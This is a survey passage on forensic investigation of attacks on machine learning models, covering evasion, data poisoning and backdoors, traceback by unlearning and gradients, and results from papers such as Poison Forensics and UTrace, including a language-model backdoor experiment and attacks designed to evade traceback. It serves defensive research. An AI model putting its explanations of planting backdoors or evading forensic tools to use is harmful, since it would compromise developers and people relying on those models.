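# Forensic Tools for Attacks on Machine Learning: Identifying the Attack, the Poisoned Data and the Source

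## What a forensic investigation of a machine learning attack tries to establish

Machine learning forensics is the investigation of successful attacks on machine learning systems. Its parent field, digital forensics, dates from the 1970s. Investigators in that field start from a break-in, an overloaded server or a leaked file and use the traces the attacker left to work back to the cause. In machine learning, investigators start from a wrong output. This output and the input that produced it make up the attack event, and a forensic tool is a method for tracing this event to its cause. A defence, by contrast, is meant to prevent, block or weaken an attack before it does harm. The field is young. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first forensic tool for manipulated training data in deep learning, the branch of machine learning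 that uses large neural networks.

### How a model learns, and how an attacker interferes

A classifier that identifies road signs in images from a car's camera contains parameters, often millions of numbers, that determine how the pixels of a photograph turn into a probability for each kind of sign. To train it, the developer gathers photographs with labels ("stop", "speed limit"), starts the parameters at random values and has the model predict labels for the photographs. A formula called the loss gives each prediction a penalty, which is small if the model gave the correct label a high probability and large if it did not. The gradient of the loss lists its slope for each parameter, which shows whether a small increase in that parameter would raise or lower the penalty, and how steeply. Training moves all the parameters a little way against the gradient, photograph after photograph, until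 the penalty stops falling. Since every photograph affects the same parameters, no separate part of the finished model holds the contribution of any one photograph.

Suppose that the car now meets a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it, and the classifier reports a speed limit.

An evasion attack would explain this. The attacker alters an input to the finished model until the model gets it wrong, without touching the training data. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Anyone with access to the model can use the gradient here too, by computing the slope of the loss for each pixel instead of each parameter and then changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The changes are often too faint for a person to see, but a printed sticker can also fool the model.

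Data poisoning would explain it equally well. The attacker places manipulated samples in the training data so that the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors among the points where such samples get in. In the road-sign case, the attacker would add photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled "speed limit". The model then acquires a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. It still classifies stop signs without a sticker correctly, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Large networks can memorise a few odd samples without getting noticeably worse at the rest, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so a backdoor can stay hidden until the trigger appears.

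A person checking the labels would catch a stop sign marked "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids detection by this check because every sample has a label that looks correct, and the attacker alters only the image, usually imperceptibly. Some clean-label attacks plant a trigger. Others use no trigger and target one chosen photograph, which the attacker later submits unaltered. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels.

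### The questions in their order

The misread sign may not be the result of an attack, because classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image model, correctly labels 76.5% of unaltered photographs on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, so almost a quarter of its answers are wrong without any attack. The investigator therefore needs to compare the model's reading of the misread sign with its readings of the same sign without the sticker, other stop signs with it, and signs with stickers of another colour. If the reading changes whenever a yellow sticker appears, a random error is unlikely, but there may still be no attacker. The training set may have held a batch of speed-limit signs that happened to carry yellow stickers, and the model may have learned the link by accident.

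If there was an attack, the next step is to identify its type. A sticker that reliably causes a wrong answer fits both evasion and a backdoor, which differ in whether the attacker tampered with the training data. Shan and colleagues propose a test based on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been used. They split the training data into two groups, make the model unlearn each in turn, and check whether the wrong answer persists. A planted behaviour should survive the unlearning of innocent data. An adversarial example or an ordinary error depends on fine details of the model, so unlearning any large share of the data should disturb it. They tried the test on four evasion attacks across five datasets, with 100 samples for each pairing, and on 100 ordinary errors per dataset. It never mistook any of these for poisoning. However, the test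 does not distinguish evasion from ordinary error, so it cannot replace the comparisons with and without the sticker.

Attack attribution, which means inferring the method, settings or model behind an attack, requires different evidence: the altered input, preferably the unaltered original, and a collection of known attacks to compare them with. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded a programme on this problem. Attribution can narrow the list of suspects. Some evasion methods require the model's parameters, while others only require sending inputs and reading the outputs, so a method that requires the parameters suggests that the attacker had access to the model or a close copy. Knowing the method doesn't identify the attacker, because researchers publish attack code and two people who download the same program leave similar marks.

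When the attack is poisoning, the investigator tries to find the samples, documents or contributors responsible, which is called traceback. This requires the full training set and the model as well as the event. Traceback is hard because poisoned samples act as a group. One photograph with a sticker has very little effect on the model, but several hundred create the backdoor. Searching every possible subset of the training data is infeasible, so Shan and colleagues remove whole clusters of innocent samples until only the responsible ones remain. The responsible samples may be only some of the poisoned ones. If two attackers poisoned the same model independently, traceback from the misread stop sign should return only the samples that caused that error.

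The result is a list of files. To trace these files to a supplier, the investigator needs provenance records, which show where the data came from and who handled it. If the developer mixed photographs from five vendors in one folder, analysing the model cannot recover these records. When contributors train a model together without showing one another their data, as hospitals or banks might, the set-up itself links the data to each contributor. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) scores each contributor directly for this setting, partly because scores for single samples could leak private information. Ordinarily, the link depends on logs, and Shan and colleagues call the trustworthiness of such logs an open problem.

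Actor attribution means naming the person or organisation behind the attack. It is the last step and the one that relies least on machine learning. The vendor whose photographs carried the stickers may have planted them, bought them in good faith, or had an intruder on its server. Investigators can distinguish these possibilities using access logs, accounts, payments and witnesses, but not by examining the model. Shan and colleagues want provenance records and a human check before anybody acts on a traceback result, partly because an attacker can stage a false flag, an attack designed to implicate someone innocent.

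Investigators can skip a step. One tool, for example, can find the poisoned samples without information about the attack method. But one finding does not establish another. Investigators may be right that 500 photographs caused an error and wrong that the vendor was the attacker.

### How to count a tool's mistakes

Researchers often use three measures to evaluate a forensic tool. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples, or innocent contributors, that it flags.

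An invented example shows why one of these measures is not enough. The road-sign training set holds 50,000 photographs, 500 of them poisoned. A tool flags 600 photographs, of which 480 are poisoned. Its recall is 96% and its false positive rate is about 0.24% (120 out of 49,500), but its precision is only 80%, so one in five flagged photographs is clean. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as poison becomes rarer, and Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks need control of less than 1% of the training set.

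Shan and colleagues ask for high precision because a false positive can lead to a false accusation, and for high recall because several parties may have worked together and a tool that misses samples may miss one of them. Rose and colleagues judge their tool mainly by how many guilty contributors it finds at a low false positive rate. Wrongly flagging a contributor is more serious than wrongly flagging one photograph among hundreds, because the contributor is a hospital or a company that may face legal consequences.

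### How far robust training gets

If defences worked well enough, there would be little to investigate. The most studied defences are robust training methods, which train a model so that altered inputs or poisoned data change its behaviour less.

Against evasion, the main technique is adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write it as a contest between two optimisers:

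$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x_i'\in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big),\qquad S(x)=\{x':\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The inner part searches for the altered image x′ that gives the highest loss L for the correct label y, within a distance ε of the original x. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to minimise that worst loss, summed over all training images. On CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues approximate the inner search in ten steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any that exceed the limit back within it. This repeats for every image in every round, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

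The gains are large but incomplete. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the results of 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024. The table compares the most robust of these with newer and simpler models. The limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Test | Model | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | most robust in Bunzel's collection | 93.6% | 75.3% |
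| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet | adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | most robust in Bunzel's collection | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | 76.3% | 56.4% |

The two ResNet-50 rows, both from *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, show the tradeoff most clearly. The same kind of network gains 29 points of accuracy under attack and loses 14 points on ordinary photographs. The best ImageNet model is far more accurate in both cases, but sources differ on its accuracy under attack, which *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* reports as 58.9%. By either figure, the model still misclassifies more than a third of the images under attack.

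Bunzel compared robust models across the whole collection with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The robust ones lose between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average, depending on the test. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because they had no exact match, so the figures are approximate. Robust training also takes a lot of data. Huang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images to reach their CIFAR-10 result, while the dataset itself has 50,000 real training photographs. More scale will help only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and explains that this is partly because some of the altered images fool people as well. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current systems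 that combine images and text, a newer kind of model, are also vulnerable to altered pictures.

The percentages in the table apply only to attacks that stay within the limit, which allows a slight change to every pixel. A yellow sticker exceeds the limit because it changes a few pixels completely. A car maker that had bought the most robust model in the table would therefore have no figure for the case at the junction.

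Rose and colleagues divide defences against poisoning into heuristic ones, which rely on assumptions about what clean data or an attack looks like, and certified ones, which give a guarantee. Most certified defences train many models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A flipped label sits in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models classify a road sign, with 71 voting "stop" and 20 voting "speed limit", the runner-up. Each vote that switches from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two, so 25 switched votes still leave "stop" ahead by 46 to 45. The prediction therefore provably survives any 25 flipped labels.

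This calculation assumes that one flipped label is enough to control a model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead compute how many flips it would take to change each model's prediction, and get stronger guarantees from far fewer parts. On CIFAR-10, with ten parts, half of the correctly classified test images keep their predicted label whichever 219 training labels are flipped; with 1,000 parts, the number is 173. Their calculation is exact only for an idealised network of infinite width, and it covers only flipped labels, not altered images such as photographs with stickers added. Even a vendor who supplies just 1% of a set of 50,000 photographs controls 500 of them, well above either number.

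Ensembles also reduce accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the ordinary accuracy of a plain ensemble with 100 parts fell to just over 20% on one dataset of linked records. The paper's method restores it to between 70% and 80% in most cases.

Developers can also inspect data before training on it, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass safety screening and still do harm.

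### The case for investigating afterwards

Shan and colleagues start from the observation that new defences are "routinely broken soon after their release by more powerful attacks". Breaking them is also becoming automated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent built on a language model broke 9 of 51 published defences in their original code, and 18 of 24 in a set rewritten as exercises. The models behind such agents have improved a great deal since those results from March 2025.

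Their argument for forensics is that an investigator knows more than a defender. A defender has to find a weakness that nobody has used yet. The backdoor in the road-sign classifier has no effect until a sticker appears, so the defender must search 50,000 photographs or millions of parameters for anything odd, without knowing which sign, sticker or wrong answer is involved. The investigator knows all three and also has more time, since an inquiry can take hours while a filter in a running system must respond at once. A defence also protects only the stage at which it runs, so an attacker can bypass data cleaning by breaking into the server after the developer has cleaned the data but before training starts.

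As a partial test, Shan and colleagues ran four existing defences after the attack, as if they were forensic tools. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the model, achieved 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. It found nothing when tested on a face-recognition backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses, where their own tool achieved 99.5% precision and 97.1% recall. This supports the claim that a good defence is not necessarily a good forensic tool. It is weaker evidence that knowledge of the event makes the difference, because the tools also differ in other ways.

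Forensic investigation can also deter attackers. An attacker stopped by a filter can easily adjust and try again, but one who faces investigators has to escape every time, because a single successful traceback is enough to bring consequences. Shan and colleagues suggest that forensics could even end the arms race between attackers and defenders.

That claim goes further than the evidence. Forensic tools face an arms race too, and Rose and colleagues designed poisoning attacks that evade earlier traceback methods. A more basic limit is that traceback happens after the attack. By the time anyone traces the sticker, the car has driven through the junction. With a spam filter, letting one bad message through may be acceptable if it improves later security. For a car, traceback is a poor substitute for prevention, and neither research group proposes it as one. Rose and colleagues describe it as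 an additional layer of defense for attacks that get past the others.

An investigation also depends on someone noticing the failure. If a car ignores a stop sign on an empty road, no attack event reaches an investigator. Clean-label attacks without a trigger are even harder to notice, because the input is an unaltered photograph and the failure looks like an ordinary classifier error. Reports can also be dishonest. The design of Rose and colleagues assumes that the people who submit events are not malicious. A malicious submitter could flood the service with cases or choose an event to incriminate a particular contributor. Rose and colleagues point to cryptographic safeguards that a developer could add.

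The evidence must also survive until the investigation. Shan and colleagues' traceback method needs the complete training data, but privacy law may require contributors to delete their data once training is over. Rose and colleagues avoid this problem by storing compact records of gradients during training, so the developer must prepare for an investigation before there is a known attack.

Deterrence depends on every step from noticing an attack to punishing the attacker, and the tool handles only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that operators notice half of all attacks, that traceback finds the right samples in 97% of these, that the records lead to a person half the time, and that courts can punish one such person in five. The chance of punishment is then just under 5%, and a perfect tool would raise it only to 5%. Shan and colleagues argue by analogy with other fields of computer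 security and don't provide the figures that would matter most, on how often attackers are noticed and caught and how they respond. The argument that one success is enough also assumes that the attacker has a lasting identity. That is true of a data vendor with a contract, a bank account and other customers to lose, but the argument hardly applies to someone who uploads altered photographs to a public website under a throwaway name, from a country that will not cooperate.

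Repair requires less information, because a developer can act without knowing who was behind the attack. A developer who learns that the stickers came through one vendor's deliveries can stop buying from that vendor, and one who finds a breached server can secure it.

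## Removal experiments: finding poisoned samples by taking data away

A developer can retrain a classifier without a batch of photographs to test whether they made it misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. If the new classifier reads the sign correctly, the attack depended on the batch. If it still reports a speed limit, the batch appears not to be responsible. This reasoning is counterfactual because it treats data as responsible for an attack if the attack would have failed without that data.

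A developer who applied this test to one photograph at a time would miss the poison. If 500 stickered photographs created the backdoor, removing any one of them leaves 499, and the backdoor still works.

Faster estimates of each sample's effect have the same problem. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how a model's answer would change if one sample had counted for less in training. On a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, precision and recall stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues therefore search for groups of samples and test only whether the attack still works without each group, which is easier to determine than how much each sample contributed.

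### How the search works

The Poison Forensics tool tracks the loss on the attack event, an input $x_a$ with the wrong label $y_a$. It measures the loss against $y_a$, so a low loss means that the model assigns a high probability to the attacker's label, and a rising loss means that the attack is failing.

The tool begins by computing a gradient for every training sample $x$:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big)$$

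Here $F$ is the trained model, $\theta$ is the parameters of its last layer, and NULL is an artificial label meaning "nothing learned", which gives every class the same probability. The gradient shows how the last layer would have to change for the model to lose what it learned from that sample. Samples that shaped the model in similar ways have similar gradients. Only the stickered stop signs trained the model to link a sticker with a speed limit, so their gradients should lie close together and away from the rest. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the poisoned images lay on average 0.19 from the centre of the poisoned group and 0.65 from the centre of the clean images, on a normalised scale.

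A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then splits the gradients into two groups. The tool takes one cluster, $D_1$, and makes the model unlearn it. Full retraining would be slow, so the tool continues training the existing model $F$ for a while with a different goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell\big(F(x),y\big)\Big)$$

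The left-hand sum pushes the model towards equal probabilities on the cluster, and the right-hand sum keeps its answers correct on the rest of the training set $D$. The resulting model, $F^-$, stands in for one that never saw the cluster. If the loss on the attack event has not risen, the tool clears the cluster:

$$\ell\big(F(x_a),y_a\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(F^-(x_a),y_a\big)$$

The tool sets the cleared samples aside, splits the remainder in two and repeats the test. The cleared samples still count as training data in later tests, so the tool always examines a cluster alongside the rest of the training data. When it can no longer split or clear anything, it reports the remaining samples as the data responsible for the attack.

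The loss often falls when clean data goes, because the poison then makes up a larger share of the training set. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and 20,000 clean ones leave, the poisoned share rises from 10% to about 17%. Shan and colleagues support the rule with a short proof. Let $\alpha$ be the clean share before the removal and $\alpha^-$ the clean share afterwards, and let $L_b$ and $L_p$ be a model's average loss on clean and on poisoned data. Training finds the $F$ that minimises $\alpha L_b+(1-\alpha)L_p$, and after the removal it finds the $F^-$ that minimises the same expression with $\alpha^-$. Each model does at least as well as the other by its own measure. Multiplying the first of these inequalities by $\alpha^-$ and the second by $\alpha$, then adding them, cancels $L_b$ and leaves

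$$(\alpha-\alpha^-)\big(L_p(F)-L_p(F^-)\big)\ge 0$$

If removing the cluster lowers the loss on poisoned data, the proportion of clean samples in the remaining data cannot have risen, so the proportion of poisoned samples in the cluster was no higher than in the full dataset.

This proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. A version for finite data requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal low points where training can get stuck, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. The mathematics makes the rule plausible, but the case for using it on real networks rests on experiments. The rule also clears a cluster on a tie, although a tie proves nothing because the product is then zero whatever the shares are.

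### Results on image and malware classifiers

In the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the attacker adds a yellow square to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and labels them as the target class. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so each loss can be converted to an approximate probability. It is approximate because the published losses are averages.

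| Model | Loss on the attack event | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | about 91% |
| After unlearning an innocent cluster | 0.02 | about 98% |
| After unlearning the poisoned cluster | 6.91 | about 0.1% |

A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would give the attacker's label 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. The final probability is far below 10%, so unlearning the poison made the attacker's label unlikely rather than just making the model uncertain.

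The search took 3.2 rounds on average and reached 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall. This means the tool found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones.

In 2022, Shan and colleagues tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack events for each combination. All the models were image or malware classifiers.

| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
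|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (yellow square) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets (yellow square) | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (optimised trigger) | 2.6 million face images | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor (eyeglasses) | 762 face images | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
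| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 program files | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The times are for one machine with a single graphics processor. Five machines cut the longest search from 209 minutes to 50.

Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are clean-label attacks without a trigger. Bullseye Polytope is the hardest test of the search because it poisons only 0.01% of CIFAR-10, about five images. The gradients of these images lie in the gaps between groups of clean images rather than in a distant cluster of their own, and the tool needed an average of 10.7 rounds to isolate them.

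Recall is lowest where some of the poisoned samples did not work. When Shan and colleagues let the Bullseye Polytope attacker alter the images more strongly, the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 98% and recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%. For the eyeglasses attack, they removed the poisoned photographs that the tool had missed and ran the attack again. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

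The missed samples therefore added little to an attack that had plenty of other poison. They might still be harmful on their own, which matters to a developer who deletes the flagged images and retrains. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining on data that still contains unidentified poison brings the trigger back. The leave-out test cannot show whether 55 leftover images in CIFAR-10 would be enough to do this.

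### Defences put to forensic use

Shan and colleagues ran four defences as forensic tools. One of them, Spectral Signatures, looks for training samples that stand out along the main direction of variation in the network's internal features. Its precision was 93% to 96% against BadNets and Trojan, but only 43% on the eyeglasses backdoor and 2% on the malware backdoor. Another, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a backdoor's trigger, and Shan and colleagues then searched the training set for samples that activate the network in a similar way. This worked well on the simple BadNets and Trojan attacks, but Neural Cleanse recovered no trigger for the eyeglasses backdoor or for the malware backdoor, whose real trigger consists of 128 features of a program file instead of a small patch on an image.

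For the clean-label attacks without a trigger, Shan and colleagues used Deep k-NN, which compares each sample's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features, and a filter that flags samples far from the centre of their class. Precision ranged from 35% to 58% and recall from 43% to 80%. This is much better than random guessing, to which they compare it, because at most 1% of the samples were poisoned and random flags would be right at most 1% of the time. But a list on which about half the entries are clean has little value as evidence against a supplier.

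### Telling poison from other errors, and attempts to evade the search

The unlearning test that separates poisoning from evasion and ordinary error is the first round of this search. If the tool can clear neither cluster, it concludes that poisoning was not the cause. The test never mistook other errors for poisoning, but it could miss real poisoning if an attacker managed to spread the poison over both clusters. Unlearning either cluster would then weaken the attack, so the tool would clear neither and wrongly report an ordinary error.

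Shan and colleagues therefore tested countermeasures against their own tool. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and how the tool computes its gradients. Such an attacker can try to make poisoned samples resemble clean ones, fill the space between the two groups, or divide the poison between clusters. In most of these tests, the countermeasures weakened the attack more than they weakened the tool. For example, disguising the poison in a face-recognition attack reduced the tool's precision from 99.5% to 95.9% but cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%.

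They report a maximum loss of precision or recall of less than 4%. Their results include a larger loss, from 99.8% to 94.1%, in a test where the attack still worked about one time in five. That loss is still modest, but the tests cover only evasions that the tool's designers thought of.

### What the method takes for granted

Poison Forensics can only return samples from the data it receives. A company that downloads a trained model and adapts it with its own photographs has only those photographs to search, so it cannot find the cause if someone poisoned the original model's training data. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker poisoned at most half of the training set and did not interfere with the training process, for instance by editing the model's parameters directly.

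The search also depends on the unlearning step. If the extra training leaves the backdoor in place, the loss doesn't rise, and the tool wrongly marks a poisoned cluster as clean. Such failures are common when developers use unlearning to repair poisoned models. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poison, even when given the exact samples to forget. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 models with up to 5,000 flipped labels or 5,000 backdoored images and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

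Unlearning has to achieve less in a forensic test than in a repair, because the loss only has to rise. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor, it rose by almost seven. The failures elsewhere do not invalidate the 2022 results, but they are a reason to check the unlearning step on known poison before relying on it for a new kind of attack or model.

### When the attack needs clean data

The rule for clearing a cluster assumes that an attack doesn't depend on innocent data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found attacks that depend on it. In one experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000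 clean images (unpatched and correctly labelled) of the digits 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%, while the network read at most 0.3% of unpatched digits as 7. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the effect.

They found the same pattern in language models. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to reply only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never replied in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the prompts without his name. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps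 produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training can tie the German to either, and it favours the task because the task is a much larger part of each example. Chat prompts don't contain the number task, so the German never appears there. Clean examples show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They capture this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

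$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and a perfect match ($q=1$), the full mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gives a strength of 0.76. Without the clean lists it is 0.03, and without the poisoned lists it is zero. Removing either batch destroys the backdoor.

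An investigator who starts from a patched 8 that the network classified as a 7 could therefore go wrong. Suppose the tool first clears the correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, then separates the 500 poisoned digits from the 9,000 clean ones. Unlearning the poisoned digits raises the loss, but unlearning the clean ones may raise it too. If the tool can clear neither group, it reports all 9,500 images, and its precision is about 5%. The list would include an honest supplier's digits because the attack depended on them.

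This is a prediction, since Clarke and colleagues did not run a forensic tool. Unlearning a group of clean digits, which makes the network unsure about them, might also affect the backdoor differently from leaving them out of training. The danger is limited to attacks that spread beyond the kind of input the attacker poisoned. Patched digits from 0 to 4 came out as 7 almost every time, with or without the clean data. The road-sign backdoor does not depend on such spread, because the attacker put stickers on stop signs both in training and in the street. The proof by Shan and colleagues also covers only the loss on data of the same kind as the poison.

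The attacks in the earlier poisoning studies that Clarke and colleagues review did not need clean data. Their own language experiments adapted two small models, and they did not test the effect in pretraining or when training changes all the parameters of a larger model. Attacks that need clean data may be rare in practice. But because they are possible, an investigator cannot clear a suspicious file by training a model on it alone and finding no effect. The 5,000 number lists would pass that test. Poison Forensics avoids this mistake because it keeps the rest of the training data in place each time it tests a cluster.

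### Removing one contributor at a time

When several organisations train a model together, an investigator may want to identify the contributor responsible for a failure rather than individual samples. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this in secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets servers train a model on data they cannot read. The tool, which Rose and colleagues call Camel, unlearns each contributor's whole dataset in turn and checks whether the wrong answer disappears.

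Most of the work happens before any attack event arrives. In Rose and colleagues' measurements for a CIFAR-10 model, preparing the unlearned models took 696 hours if the servers can be trusted to follow the protocol and 2,734 hours if they cannot, which is about as long as training itself. Checking an event then takes 27 seconds on a local network, even with the protocol for untrusted servers.

Removing one contributor's data at a time can miss the source when two contributors supply the same poison. Suppose that vendors A and B each supply 250 photographs of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", and that 250 are enough to create the backdoor. A classifier trained without A's data still learns the backdoor from B's, and one trained without B's data still learns it from A's, so the test identifies neither vendor as a source.

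Rose and colleagues prove that more accurate unlearning would not solve this. Their theorem applies when a single model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible. A large network can do this with a backdoor, because no clean photograph contains the trigger, so the two sets of labels never conflict. The best models are then the same for any mixture of clean and poisoned data. With eight clean contributors and two poisoned ones, removing one poisoned dataset raises the clean share from 80% to 89%, but the set of best models changes only when both are removed. The loss on the attack event therefore need not rise after the first removal.

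Poison Forensics can avoid this problem because it groups samples by their effect on the model rather than by owner. If A's and B's photographs fall into the same cluster, the tool removes them together. Camel could test combinations of contributors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten contributors form 45 pairs, and 100 contributors form almost four million groups of four.

In practice, Camel's approximate unlearning copes with shared poison better than exact retraining would. It doesn't just leave out A's photographs but trains the model to give equal probabilities on them, and this also weakens what the model learned from B's. In an idealised analysis by Rose and colleagues, the probability of the attacker's label after unlearning one guilty contributor is

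$$p=\mu+s\Big(\frac{1}{C}-\mu\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability before unlearning, $s$ is that contributor's share of the poison and $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a model that is certain of the attacker's answer, unlearning one of two equally guilty contributors lowers the probability from 100% to 55%. With four guilty contributors it falls only to 77.5%. Unlearning an innocent contributor leaves it at 100%, so the guilty ones still stand out. The signal is much weaker if the model was never confident in the wrong answer. Starting from 20%, unlearning one of four guilty contributors lowers the probability by only 2.5 points.

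Rose and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors. They set the accusation threshold so that it would flag about 0.1% of contributors when the wrong answer was an ordinary error. The table gives the share of guilty contributors that unlearning identified.

| Attack | One guilty | Two guilty | Three guilty | Four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
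| Subpopulation (mislabels a group of similar images) | 92% | 55% | 20% | 2% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 79% | 47% | 23% | 9% |
| Witches' Brew | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 22% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

BadNets, a strong and simple backdoor, behaves as the formula predicts, and unlearning found every guilty contributor even when there were four. When only one was guilty, unlearning also flagged 2.5% of the innocent contributors, far more than the threshold was meant to allow. A confident backdoor has a loss close to zero, and small disturbances from unlearning clean data can change that loss by several orders of magnitude, so a reliable threshold is hard to set.

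For the subpopulation attack, much of the failure also comes from the threshold. Ranking the contributors by their loss still put the guilty ones at or near the top. With four guilty contributors, the threshold caught only 2% of them, but the ranking had an average precision of 0.98, where 1 means that every guilty contributor ranks above every innocent one. An investigator could use this ranking to decide whose records to examine first, but not whom to accuse.

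Noisy labels also make the ranking less accurate. Rose and colleagues designed this attack to exploit the weakness in the formula by keeping the model's confidence in the wrong answer low. With two guilty contributors, average precision fell to 0.48. They ran these tests to compare unlearning with UTrace, their own gradient-based tool, and chose the unlearning settings themselves, so a better-tuned version of Camel might do somewhat better.

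## Gradient experiments: finding poisoned samples and their contributors from training records

Two vendors who supply the same poison can defeat a removal test, because the backdoor survives when only one vendor's photographs are removed. A second method of data attribution examines how the model learned, without removing any data. If a training step on a photograph made the model more likely to read the stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, that photograph is suspect, even if another vendor supplied similar ones. The evidence comes from the photograph's gradient, which shows the direction in which it pushed the model's parameters.

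### From influence functions to gradient similarity

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on the attack event would rise if one training sample had been missing. Let $z$ be the sample, $e$ the event with the attacker's label, and $g(z)$ and $g(e)$ their gradients in the finished model. With $n$ training samples, the estimate is

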